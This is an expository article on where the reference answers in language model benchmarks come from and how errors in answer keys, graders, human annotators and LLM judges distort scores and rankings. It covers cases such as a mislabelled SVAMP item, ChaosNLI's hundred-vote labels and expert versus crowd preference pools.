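# Sources of Ground Truth in Language Model Evaluation

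## What a reference answer is and how its errors change a score

Researchers evaluate a language model by giving it a set of questions or tasks, called a benchmark, and counting how many it gets right. Each question or task is an item. Every item needs a reference, which is what the model's output must agree with to count as right, such as a stored answer, a category that human readers chose, or a test program. A benchmark's references, taken together and treated as correct, are usually called ground truth. They can still be wrong, because the people, programs and other models that produce them all make mistakes.

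*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and split each into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give a short answer to each problem, and the metric is exact match with a stored answer. Exact match was by far the most common metric, and 81.3% of the benchmarks used it for at least part of their scoring. Exact-match scores are reliable only if the stored answers are correct.

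### One item from prompt to score

SVAMP, a benchmark of elementary arithmetic problems, has an item about 14 bags that hold equal numbers of cookies. There are 28 cookies and 86 candies in total, and the question is how many bags of cookies there are. The evaluator's software puts the question into a prompt, perhaps with an instruction to reason step by step and finish with a number. Suppose the model writes a few lines that end in 14. The output then goes to a grader, which may be a person, a rule, a program or another model. Here, the grader is a short program that extracts the final number and compares it with the answer key, the stored list of correct answers, one for each item. The key has 2 for this item, so the program records a zero. After the last item, the evaluator averages the ones and zeros to get the model's accuracy.

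The model was right. The question gives the number of bags, and 2 is the number of cookies in each. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found this item while rechecking fifteen older benchmarks for *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They distinguish a wrong key, which a checker can correct, from a badly written question, which has no correct answer. For example, one badly written GSM8K question starts with ten stalls of cows and then spreads new cows over twenty stalls. They corrected the wrong keys and removed the badly written questions.

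The program may have recorded that zero without anyone checking it. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a measurement network of nine countries and the European Union, defines an automated evaluation as one in which no person directly judges whether individual outputs are correct. It advises evaluators to compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample and to read the transcripts of failed runs.

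### Five sources of reference

The table lists the five sources of reference answers, with an everyday example of each. The last column shows what each reference answer depends on, which is what to check if the answer seems wrong.

| Source | Everyday example | What the reference depends on |
|---|---|---|
| People | Three readers decide whether a restaurant review is favourable, and the evaluator stores the label that most of them chose | The judgement of those readers |
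| An older dataset | A benchmark builder copies a driving-theory quiz from a website, answers included | The makers of the quiz |
| A written rule | The prompt asks for a reply of under 50 words, and a script counts the words | The wording of the rule |
| Running a program | The model writes a function that sorts lists, and the evaluator runs it on a few lists | What the machine does with those lists |
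| Another language model | A second model writes the answer key, or reads the output and gives a verdict | That model's output |

Earlier classifications cover parts of this list. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) separates public benchmarks, "golden" sets that people annotate, and "silver" sets of synthetic data, but has no category for rules or for running code. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys the automatic checkers that developers use to train models, and sorts them into programs that compare a final answer with a stored one, programs that run the response, and language models that judge it.

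Bean and colleagues found that only 33.6% of benchmarks took their items from a single source. Handcrafted items appeared in 43.3%, data reused from existing benchmarks in 42.6%, and material generated by a language model in 31.2%. These figures describe where the items came from, not the answers, but a reused item usually keeps its original answer.

The rule that compares answers is different from the source of the reference, though the two are easy to confuse. In the cookie example, a rule compared two numbers, but the reference answer, 2, came from SVAMP. The word-count example has no stored answer, so the rule alone determines what is correct.

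### Errors in the reference and errors in the grader

The cookie item has a wrong reference, and a better grader would not fix it, because the program correctly reported that 14 and 2 differ. A grader can also fail when the reference is right. Gupta and Joshi give the example of "1/2" and "0.5", which are equal, although a program that compares strings of characters may not accept one for the other. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) records a real case in which the reference was f(x) = 2x and the model gave the same equation inside the typesetting command that draws a box around a final answer. A strict checking script rejected the answer, but two more tolerant programs and a language model accepted it. Correcting the answer key would not have changed this result.

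Both kinds of error look like a failure of the model on a score sheet. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which describes using coding agents to revive old software, reports 28 defects in the project's own checks. The developers had first blamed the model for all but one of them.

Errors also differ in direction. A false rejection is a correct output that the grader marks wrong, and a false acceptance is a wrong output that the grader marks correct. Many papers write "false positive" and "false negative" instead, and the meaning of those terms depends on what the checker is looking for. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, a false positive is an incorrect response that earns a reward. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026), the checker looks for criteria that the output fails to meet, so a false positive is a met criterion that the checker marks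 as unmet. The same paper notes that in benchmarks, false acceptances inflate the scores of deficient systems, while false rejections withhold credit from correct work.

One wrong key can produce both. With the cookie key, every model that answers 14 gets no credit, and a model that misreads the question and reports the number of cookies per bag gets full credit.

### From true accuracy to measured accuracy

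Algebra shows how far wrong keys move a score. Let $a$ be the model's true accuracy, the share of items it answers correctly. Let $e$ be the share of items with a wrong key, and $q$ the chance that a wrong answer from the model matches a wrong key. Assume that every item has exactly one correct answer and that the grader compares answers with keys without error. Each item then falls into one of four cells.

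| | Key correct ($1-e$) | Key wrong ($e$) |
|---|---|---|
| **Model correct** ($a$) | Credit | No credit (false rejection) |
| **Model wrong** ($1-a$) | No credit | Credit with probability $q$ (false acceptance) |

Credit comes from two of the cells, the top left and the bottom right. Adding them gives the measured accuracy $m$:

$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)\,e\,q$$

Multiplying the shares in this way requires that errors in the key be independent of whether the model answers correctly, and that the chance $q$ be the same for every item. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) states a formal version of the independence condition, in which the stored label is independent of the model's prediction given the true label.

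On a four-option multiple-choice test where 6% of the keys are wrong, $e = 0.06$. A wrong key marks one of the three wrong options as correct, and a model that errs picks one of the same three. If the model's errors are spread evenly, $q = 1/3$ and $eq = 0.02$. For a model with a true accuracy of 97%, the first term is 0.97 × 0.94 = 0.9118 and the second is 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.0006, for a score of about 91.2%. A model with a true accuracy of 95% gets 0.8930 + 0.0010, or 89.4%. The wrong keys shrink the gap between the two models from 2 points to 1.84. A perfect model scores 94%, and no model can expect a higher score as long as independence holds.

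The formula is easier to read as a straight line:

$$m = eq + (1 - e - eq)\,a$$

In the example the slope is 0.92. A positive slope below 1 narrows the gaps between models' scores but keeps their order, so independent key errors can reverse a ranking only by chance in a finite sample. Measured and true accuracy are equal at $a = q/(1+q)$, which for $q = 1/3$ is 25%, the accuracy of blind guessing on four options. Every model that does better than guessing therefore scores too low, whatever the share of wrong keys. Yes/no questions have only one wrong answer, so $q = 1$, and measured error equals $(1-2e)$ times true error, plus $e$. This formula also appears in *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (2025).

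The same equation describes errors made by graders. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges, which are language models used as graders. The judge's false rejection rate replaces $e$, and its false acceptance rate replaces $eq$. The paper's example judge rejects 10% of correct outputs and accepts 30% of incorrect ones, so $m = 0.3 + 0.6a$. This judge overrates models whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates those above it. It also shrinks a ten-point difference between two models to six points.

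An evaluator who knows both error rates can solve the equation for $a$:

$$a = \frac{m - eq}{1 - e - eq}$$

Putting in 0.9124 returns the original 97%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on using an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is. The error rates are normally estimated from a sample that people have graded, and a small sample leaves the corrected score quite uncertain.

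### Why wrong keys matter more near the ceiling

As a model improves, its own errors become rarer and false rejections become more common, because it gives more correct answers to questions whose keys are wrong. With 6% wrong keys and $q = 1/3$, a model with a true accuracy of 60% loses 42.8 points, of which 3.6, or about one in twelve, are false rejections. A model with a true accuracy of 97% loses 8.8 points, of which 5.8 are false rejections, so most of its answers that are marked wrong are actually correct.

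Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, measured the effect directly. In their task, a model picks which of a dictionary's senses a word has in a given sentence. They kept each system's answers to 4,861 items fixed and scored them against three successive answer keys. GPT-5.5 scored 85.4% under the original labels, 91.8% under a 2022 re-annotation and 95.6% after professional lexicographers had reviewed the most suspicious items. By their account, once a system passes 90%, the labels contain about as many errors as the system's answers.

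Unlike the other ten systems, SANDWiCH, a specialised program, scored lower under the newest labels than under the original ones. Its score fell from 86.6%, the highest of the eleven, to 85.2%, ten points behind GPT-5.5. The straight line cannot produce a reversal of that size. SANDWiCH must have agreed with the mistakes in the old key more often than it would have if its errors were independent of them, presumably because it learned from text with similar labels. The newest key slightly favours language models, since the lexicographers saw only items on which most of a panel of GPT-5.5 variants had disputed the label. But the order had already reversed under the 2022 labels, which predate GPT-5.5.

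Model rankings can stay the same despite errors in the reference answers when those errors are fewer or less closely tied to the models. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used test sets, and found that correcting them did not change the models' relative ranking.

A score above the ceiling suggests that the model is matching errors in the key. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a speaker on the telephone has finished a turn, estimates that 97.1% of its labels are correct and notes that a model scoring much higher would have to be agreeing with the labellers' mistakes. The estimate is based on 197 clips and one listener, and the best model scores 86.13%, well below the ceiling. A model can exceed the ceiling if its training data contains test items or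 their solutions (contamination), or if it shares errors with another model that wrote the key.

Independence also fails when benchmark builders keep only the items that a current model gets wrong, to make a test harder. Suppose they screen the four-option test with the 95% model. It fails 10.6% of the items when scored against the key. The key is wrong for about 56% of those items, compared with 6% of the original test. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) describes this enrichment in image recognition. Human checks put the share of mislabelled images in the benchmark it examined at about 36%.

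### Agreement between annotators

So far $e$ has been a known quantity. When people supply the references there is often no better key to check them against, and evaluators ask instead how often two annotators, working separately, choose the same label. Raw agreement flatters them. Two people who toss coins over a yes/no label will agree half the time. Kappa subtracts what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

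With 80% observed agreement and 50% chance agreement, kappa is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The chance term depends on how often each annotator uses each label. If both say yes to 90% of the items, they will agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them, and the same 80% observed agreement gives a kappa of about −0.11. Other versions of the statistic handle three or more annotators. On the hard items in Philippov and colleagues' study, three professional lexicographers choosing from the same list of senses reached only 0.537.

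Kappa measures how consistently annotators label items, but it doesn't directly measure whether the labels are correct. Annotators who share a misreading or follow the same faulty instructions can agree perfectly on a wrong label. A low kappa may mean that the annotators were careless or that some items have more than one defensible answer. In the second case, the measured-accuracy formula no longer applies, because it assumes that every item has exactly one defensible answer.

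## Natural language inference: a hundred people label the same sentence pair

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how they are related. The correct label is entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral otherwise. For example, "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport". The reference labels are chosen by people, who disagree on many items.

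### From five labels to one

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues built SNLI, a dataset of 570,152 sentence pairs, in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). Crowd workers read the caption of a photo they could not see, then wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Each pair's first label was the one its writer intended. For about a tenth of the pairs, including all those in the development and test sets, four more workers chose a label, and the researchers kept the label that at least three of the five people had given. About 2% of these pairs had no such majority, and the researchers left them out of their evaluations. Williams, Nangia and Bowman repeated the procedure for MNLI, which covers ten genres of written and spoken English, in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding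 through Inference* (2017).

In both datasets, all five labels matched on about 58% of the pairs. Kappa for SNLI was 0.70 overall and only 0.60 for the neutral label. On about 40% of the pairs, the stored majority label differs from at least one of the five labels, and a model that predicts a minority label gets no credit.

### A hundred new labels

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected 100 new labels per item for a dataset called ChaosNLI. They selected 1,514 SNLI items and 1,599 MNLI items on which only three of the five original annotators had chosen the majority label. They also relabelled all 1,532 development items of an abductive dataset, in which the annotator reads the beginning and end of a short story and picks the more likely of two explanations for what happened in between. Those items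 originally had one label each.

The new majority differed from the stored label on 25% of the SNLI items, 32% of the MNLI items and 11% of the abductive items. The table shows three of the sentence pairs, with two premises shortened.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Stored label | Entailment / neutral / contradiction, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry but that's how it is. | This is how things are and there are no apologies about it. | Contradiction | 48 / 12 / 40 |
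| A woman on a bench is wearing headphones. | A woman is listening to music. | Entailment | 7 / 93 / 0 |
| A person is gliding with a huge parachute. | The person is falling to safety with the parachute. | Entailment | 50 / 50 / 0 |

The label for the first pair depends on whether "sorry" is a real apology or a way of closing the subject. On the second pair, three of the original five annotators assumed that someone wearing headphones is listening to music, but 93 of the next 100 did not.

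### How often five votes miss the majority

Some of these reversals are what one would expect from a small sample. Suppose that 60% of people would label a pair entailment and 40% neutral, and that five annotators come from this population at random. The majority label will be neutral if three, four or five of them choose it:

$$10(0.4)^3(0.6)^2 + 5(0.4)^4(0.6) + (0.4)^5 = 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010 = 0.317$$

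If 60% of people favour one of two labels, the majority of a five-annotator panel will choose the less popular label about 32% of the time. With 101 annotators, the chance falls to about 2%. If 90% of people favour one label, the majority of even a five-annotator panel will choose the other less than 1% of the time, so extra annotators mainly help on contested items.

An item that splits annotators 60–40 produces a 3–2 vote only 58% of the time. Otherwise the vote is 4–1 or 5–0, and Nie and colleagues would not have selected the item. The reversal rates they found, 3.8% of SNLI's whole development set and 5.1% of MNLI's, are therefore lower bounds.

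Even with a hundred votes per item, the majority label can change when different people vote. Nie and colleagues gave 200 items from each set to a second panel of 100 new people. The second panel's majority label matched the first panel's on 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MNLI items, but it matched the stored labels on only 77.5% and 66%.

### Effects on scores and rankings

To compare models on clear and contested items, Nie and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy:

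$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of annotators who chose label $i$. Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and about 1.58 when each of the three labels gets a third of the votes. The headphones pair has an entropy of 0.37 and the apology pair 1.40. The researchers sorted the SNLI and MNLI items into five equal groups by entropy and tested nine models of the time, all related to the language model BERT. Accuracy fell from about 90% in the group with the most agreement to about 50% in the group with the least, where most models did little better than chance. Most of the errors the models shared were on contested items, where a model could improve its score further only by guessing which label had narrowly received the most votes.

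*Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, which was Meta's largest open model at the time. The paper examined 40 of its MNLI answers that counted as errors and found some ambiguity in every one. On the apology pair, the model answered contradiction, which matches the stored label but not the new majority.

Replacing the stored labels with the new majorities also changed the ranking of the models. On the 1,599 MNLI items, Mixtral 8x22B led Llama 3.1 70B by 2.6 points under the old labels and trailed it by half a point under the new ones. The reversal is larger when models are compared across the two papers. RoBERTa-large, which Nie and colleagues had trained on SNLI and MNLI, fell from 67.4% to 63.5%, while Llama 3.1 405B, a general model without that training, rose from 64.0% to 69.7%. The two teams ran their models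 differently, so the exact gap is not very informative, but the direction matches the result for SANDWiCH, which also lost its lead when new labels replaced the kind it had presumably learned from.

### Carelessness, unclear instructions or real disagreement

The minority votes may come from careless annotators, badly written items or vague instructions rather than sincere disagreement. If so, the remedy is better labelling, and a single label is still the right reference.

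Each of these causes has good evidence behind it. Bowman and colleagues caught some workers guessing at random, deleted their labels and restricted the job to about 30 people they trusted. When Nie and colleagues gave new annotators a test of five easy items, about 40% failed. Item quality matters too. *KLUE* (2021), a collection of Korean benchmarks, compares its own inference items with those of another Korean dataset, KorNLI. All four annotators matched the stored label on 71% of KLUE's pairs but on only 38% of KorNLI's.

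Bowman and colleagues discuss a pair in which one sentence reports a boat sinking in the Pacific and the other a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same event, but the pair is neutral if they may describe different events. The instructions to annotators could include a rule to settle this. In 2005 Zaenen and colleagues called for a more precise definition of the task, including how much world knowledge annotators may use. Manning replied in 2006 that the task should feel natural to untrained people, because models should learn the inferences that people make in practice. Most later datasets followed Manning's approach.

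Carelessness is the easiest of these explanations to test. Careless labels should scatter over all three options, and screening the annotators should make them rare. The annotators who passed Nie and colleagues' screening gave the expected label on about 92% of the check items, which nearly everyone had labeled the same way. A clear item might therefore get around eight stray votes in a hundred. Carelessness could explain the seven entailment votes on the headphones pair, but not the 40 contradiction votes on the apology pair or the even split on the parachute pair, where nobody chose contradiction.

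Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested more formally whether disagreement is just noise around one true answer. They took about 500 pairs from five datasets and asked 50 people per pair to rate on a slider how likely the hypothesis was, given the premise. They discarded annotators whose ratings correlated poorly with everyone else's. If disagreement is just noise, the ratings for a pair should form a single bell curve. For each pair, the researchers set ten ratings aside, fitted two models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several, and checked which better predicted the ten. Most pairs needed only one curve. But about 20% had a substantial second cluster, with a weight of more than 0.2, and for these the extra curves generally predicted the unseen ratings at least as well as the single curve. The answer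 to one such pair depended on whether swatting something has to be forceful. Collecting more ratings for these pairs would only make the two clusters easier to see.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had annotators judge the same inference from two words, two sentences, or a paragraph and a sentence. The variance of the ratings rose with the amount of context, from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56, so people may not disagree just because a single sentence leaves too much unsaid. The researchers call this result exploratory, and long texts could also raise the variance by tiring people, without any difference in interpretation. The study's measure of clustering, which random noise should affect less, doubled between words and sentences and then stayed level.

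*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) used photographs to supply the missing context. The same five annotators judged 225 SNLI hypotheses, first against the caption and later against the photo it described. Disagreement fell on 63 items and rose on 85, and the average change was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The annotators were also fairly confident when they disagreed. With captions, they rated their confidence at 4.7 out of 6 on items that split 3–2, compared with 5.4 on unanimous ones. All 225 items were labeled neutral in SNLI, so the result may not hold for other labels.

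Unclear instructions are harder to rule out than carelessness. A strict rule would settle the boat pair and perhaps the apology pair, but the benchmark would then partly measure whether a model knows the rule. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes another approach, used in the VariErr NLI dataset. Four annotators labelled 500 MNLI items and explained each label. In a second round, they judged whether each label and its explanation were valid. Labels that fail this check are probably mistakes, and the rest are defensible readings.

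### The distribution as the reference

If several readings are defensible, the reference can be the whole distribution of labels. Nie and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model assigns to the three labels with the shares of people who chose them. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

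On the MNLI items, the label distributions from two panels of 100 people were about 0.07 apart. A baseline that gives every label a probability of one third was 0.30 away from the human distribution. All nine models did no better, at about 0.31, even though some of them picked the majority label on more than 60% of the items.

Newer models do better but still fall well short of human panels. Madaan and colleagues found that larger Llama and Mistral models came closer to the human distribution than smaller ones, but even the best was much further from it than one human panel is from another. Riedler and colleagues tested 13 models that read both text and images, and found that a model's uncertainty correlated only weakly with disagreement among people (the median correlation was 0.235 for the text versions).

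Longer reasoning has not solved the problem. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave seven open models one another's written reasoning on the ChaosNLI items. On the MNLI part, the choice of reasoning text explained 99% of the variation in accuracy, while the choice of answering model explained 83% of the variation in distance from the human distribution. Reasoning thus determined the top label but had much less influence on the probabilities of the others. It still brought most models slightly closer to the human distribution. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, found on three tasks that models trained to reason through rewards for verifiably correct answers became worse at predicting disagreement, although simple step-by-step prompting helped models trained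 on human feedback. Rewarding a single correct answer may teach a model to ignore the alternatives.

Systems built for the purpose are more successful. Leonardelli and colleagues ran LeWiDi 2025, a competition in which 15 teams predicted either the distribution of labels or the label that a particular annotator would choose. One of its four datasets was VariErr NLI. The organisers scored the distributions by adding up the gaps between predicted and actual shares, so that 0 is a perfect score. Always predicting the most frequent distribution in the training data scored 0.595. Two systems tied statistically for first place:

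- The team twinhter scored 0.233 with a BERT-based model that it trained on each annotator's labels separately. The same system predicted individual annotators' labels with an error rate of 12%, compared with 35% for always choosing the most frequent label.
- The team Uncertain (Mis)Takes scored 0.308. It had a language model write 128 explanations for each item and measured how far they diverged in meaning.

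Twinhter's model also read explanations the annotators had written, which an evaluator would not normally have. A third team scored 0.382 (*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025). It showed a language model examples of each annotator's past labels, had the model predict that person's next label, and combined the predictions. Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not show whether such systems can predict new annotators' labels.

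### Dividing a budget between items and annotators

A hundred labels per item cost twenty times as much as five. Most evaluators have a fixed budget, so they must choose between labelling many items a few times each and labelling a few items many times. According to Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, two earlier studies from 2026 favoured more labels per item. One of them concluded that 1,000 labels or fewer can be enough, with more than ten per item. Both assumed that labels on different items are independent. In practice, one person labels many items, and a strict annotator is likely to be strict on all of them.

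Pandita and colleagues dropped that assumption with the help of DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had labelled for safety. Every annotator labelled every conversation, so the researchers could resample whole annotators, habits included:

1. They drew conversations and annotators at random, with replacement, and used these annotators' labels as the reference.
2. For the same conversations, they drew another group of annotators, whose labels played the part of an ideal model, A.
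3. They drew a further group and replaced a fixed share of its labels at random to create a worse model, B.
4. They scored A and B against the reference and recorded A's lead.
5. They repeated this 1,000 times, and then did the same with the labels of A and B mixed together, so that neither model was really better. The p-value is the proportion of leads from the mixed data that exceed the real ones.

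For comparison, they also drew a new set of annotators for each conversation, which removes the effect of personal habits. The table gives the smallest total number of labels, among the budgets they tried, that separated A from B at p < 0.05, with the number of labels per conversation in brackets.

| Labels altered in B | Score | Same annotators across conversations | New annotators for each conversation |
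|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Accuracy on majority labels | 5,000 (40) | 5,000 (40) |
| 30% | Jensen–Shannon distance | 1,000 (100) | 1,000 (40) |
| 20% | Accuracy on majority labels | None up to 50,000 | 25,000 (20) |
| 20% | Jensen–Shannon distance | 2,500 (100) | 2,500 (80) |

When the difference between the models was smaller, the resampling method greatly affected how many labels seemed necessary. An evaluator who treated labels as independent would expect 25,000 to reveal B's lower accuracy, but even 50,000 were not enough when the simulation kept each person's habits. Comparing whole distributions instead of majority labels took only 2,500, because a majority label discards most of the information from a hundred annotators. At 100 labels per conversation, though, 2,500 labels cover just 25 conversations, too few to represent the range of things people say to a chatbot.

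The best division also varies between datasets. In a collection of social media comments labelled for toxicity, accuracy on majority labels separated the models best with a single label per comment, while the Jensen–Shannon distance needed 10 to 20.

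## Chatbot answers compared by experts and by crowd workers

Many requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer. For example, one task in MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, is to write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. For such tasks, evaluators show an annotator two models' answers and ask which is better. The annotator's choice of one answer or a tie, called a pairwise preference label, serves as the reference for that comparison.

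A leaderboard can rank models by win rate, which is a model's average score across these labels. A win might count as one point, a tie as half a point and a loss as zero. A model that wins 50 of its 100 comparisons, ties 20 and loses 30 then has a win rate of 60%.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) introduced MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. The site collected about 30,000 votes in its first month from whoever visited. Other evaluators hire crowd workers or specialists. If these groups prefer different answers, the leaderboard rankings could depend on who voted.

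### Two annotator pools, the same comparisons

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked for this effect in two datasets. MultiPref, which Miranda and colleagues released in 2024, has 10,461 comparisons among six models. Two crowd workers and two experts, who had passed a screening, judged each comparison on a five-point scale. The human votes for MT-Bench also cover six models. Some votes come from the benchmark's authors and the rest from experts they recruited, and both groups judged 292 of the same comparisons.

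Two people form a majority only when they agree, and the two MultiPref experts disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons. Jha's main analysis therefore kept only the comparisons on which each pool was unanimous.

| Dataset | Pools | Comparisons | Majority label differs | Winner reverses | Models that change rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Crowd workers and experts | 2,885 | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
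| MT-Bench | Authors and recruited experts | 246 | 30.5% | 8.5% | 0 of 6 |

In a reversal, the two pools pick opposite winners. In the other disagreements, one pool declares a tie. Jha also sorted the MultiPref comparisons by the difference in quality between the two models. The pools disagreed about as often when the models were far apart in quality as when they were closely matched, so similar quality does not explain the disagreement.

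Expertise may not explain all of it either. Suppose that 80% of people, expert or not, prefer answer A and 20% prefer B. Two people drawn at random will both choose A with probability 0.64 and both choose B with probability 0.04. If two such pairs are each unanimous, the chance that they name opposite winners is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.64 \times 0.04}{(0.64 + 0.04)^2} \approx 0.11$$

Two pairs of annotators from the same population can therefore reverse each other 11% of the time. MultiPref has only two experts per comparison, so it cannot show how often one pair of experts would reverse another. The 9.2% measures how much the stored label depends on which people were hired, and their training may account for only part of that.

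### Why the ranking did not move

When a comparison is reversed, one model loses a point and the other gains it. If a model gains as many points from reversals as it loses, its win rate stays the same.

Jha also ranked the models on all 10,461 MultiPref comparisons, counting a split pair of annotators as a vote for A if either chose A, and otherwise as a vote for B. Under this rule, the pools picked opposite winners on 29.8% of comparisons, but the two rankings were still identical. Each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons, of which roughly 1,040 would be reversals. If each reversal were equally likely to help or hurt the model, the net change would typically be about $\sqrt{1040} \approx 32$ points, or 0.9% of its comparisons.

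Switching from experts to crowd workers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Random disagreement would produce a spread of only about one point, so the two groups probably have somewhat different tastes, and some models benefit from the difference. Averaging judgments removes random disagreement but not a shared preference for one model's style.

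The rule for resolving split votes can affect a ranking more than the choice of annotator pool. Jha tried five rules, and four left the ranking unchanged. The fifth, which put A ahead of a tie and a tie ahead of B, changed the rank of four of the six models. Jha attributes this to the dataset's labels, which favour B over A by 1.78 to 1, because reversing the rule's order of preference left every model's rank unchanged.

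### From six models to ten

Two neighbours on a leaderboard swap places if the difference between their shifts is larger than the gap between them. Jha puts the standard deviation of that difference at 2.6 points. If the shifts follow a bell curve, the chance of a swap across a gap of $g$ points is $\Phi(-g/2.6)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The gaps on the MultiPref leaderboard were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. For the 0.8-point gap, the chance of a swap is 38%, though those two models stayed in order.

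Jha then asked what would happen on a longer leaderboard. With $K$ models spread evenly over the same 20-point range, and each neighbouring pair treated as independent, the chance of at least one swap is

$$P = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{2.6}\right)^{K-1}, \qquad g = \frac{20.1}{K-1}$$

This formula closely reproduces Jha's figures. With six models spaced 4 points apart, the chance of at least one swap is 0.28. With ten models spaced 2.2 points apart, it rises to 0.86, because each pair is closer and there are more pairs. With twenty models, it is 0.9997.

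The estimate assumes that the shifts are independent across models and follow a bell curve, and that models outside the dataset would shift by similar amounts. Jha regards it as a lower bound for real leaderboards, whose models cluster more tightly. To support the estimate, Jha resampled the MultiPref comparisons many times and found at least one displaced model in 28% of the resamples, which matches the formula's figure for six models. The match is weaker support than it appears, because the formula assumes even spacing while the resampling used the real gaps. With the real gaps, the formula gives about 60%. The figures for ten and twenty models are therefore rough, though the chance of a swap must rise as more models fall within the same range.

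A swap may also be unimportant. On a twenty-model leaderboard, it could involve two models one point apart, which a careful reader would already treat as tied. Jha's result comes from a single-author preprint covering two datasets with only six models each, and it gives no reason to expect that a different pool would rank a weak model first.

Rankings differed more in machine translation, where Freitag and colleagues found in 2021 that professional translators and crowd workers, using different rating procedures, ranked systems substantially differently. If experts and crowd workers rank systems similarly in one dataset, that is therefore weak evidence that they are interchangeable in another.

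### Which humans a judge agrees with

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so many evaluators use an LLM judge and cite its agreement with people as evidence that it works. Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. An agreement rate is an average over individual items, but errors do not cancel in it as they do in a win rate. When two pools of raters disagree on a comparison, the judge's verdict can count as correct under one pool's labels and wrong under the other's.

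Jha had three open models judge a sample of 2,500 MultiPref comparisons, showing them each pair of answers in both orders. The table covers the comparisons on which a model gave the same verdict both times.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 |

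All three judges agreed more with the crowd workers than with the experts, but the effect was modest. When Jha included the comparisons on which a judge contradicted itself, the differences fell to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and two of the three confidence intervals reached zero. Small changes in procedure had larger effects. Swapping the order of the answers reversed the verdict on 24% to 45% of comparisons, depending on the judge. In a separate test, one judge gave the same verdict on only 47% of comparisons when Jha changed only the format of its reply.

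It is unknown why the judges leaned towards the crowd. Jha first suspected that noise in their verdicts was hiding part of the effect. If so, the most consistent judge should have leaned furthest towards the crowd, but it leaned least, and Jha withdrew the explanation. The models may also lean this way because developers trained them on crowd workers' preferences, but Jha had no information about their training data.

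Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found a much larger difference in the opposite direction, with one LLM judge agreeing more with experts than with crowd workers. The data came from SummEval, a benchmark in which 16 systems each summarise the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The ratings of the judge, Qwen2.5-32B, had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowd workers'. An evaluator could therefore make the same judge look well validated or useless by choosing which panel to compare it with.

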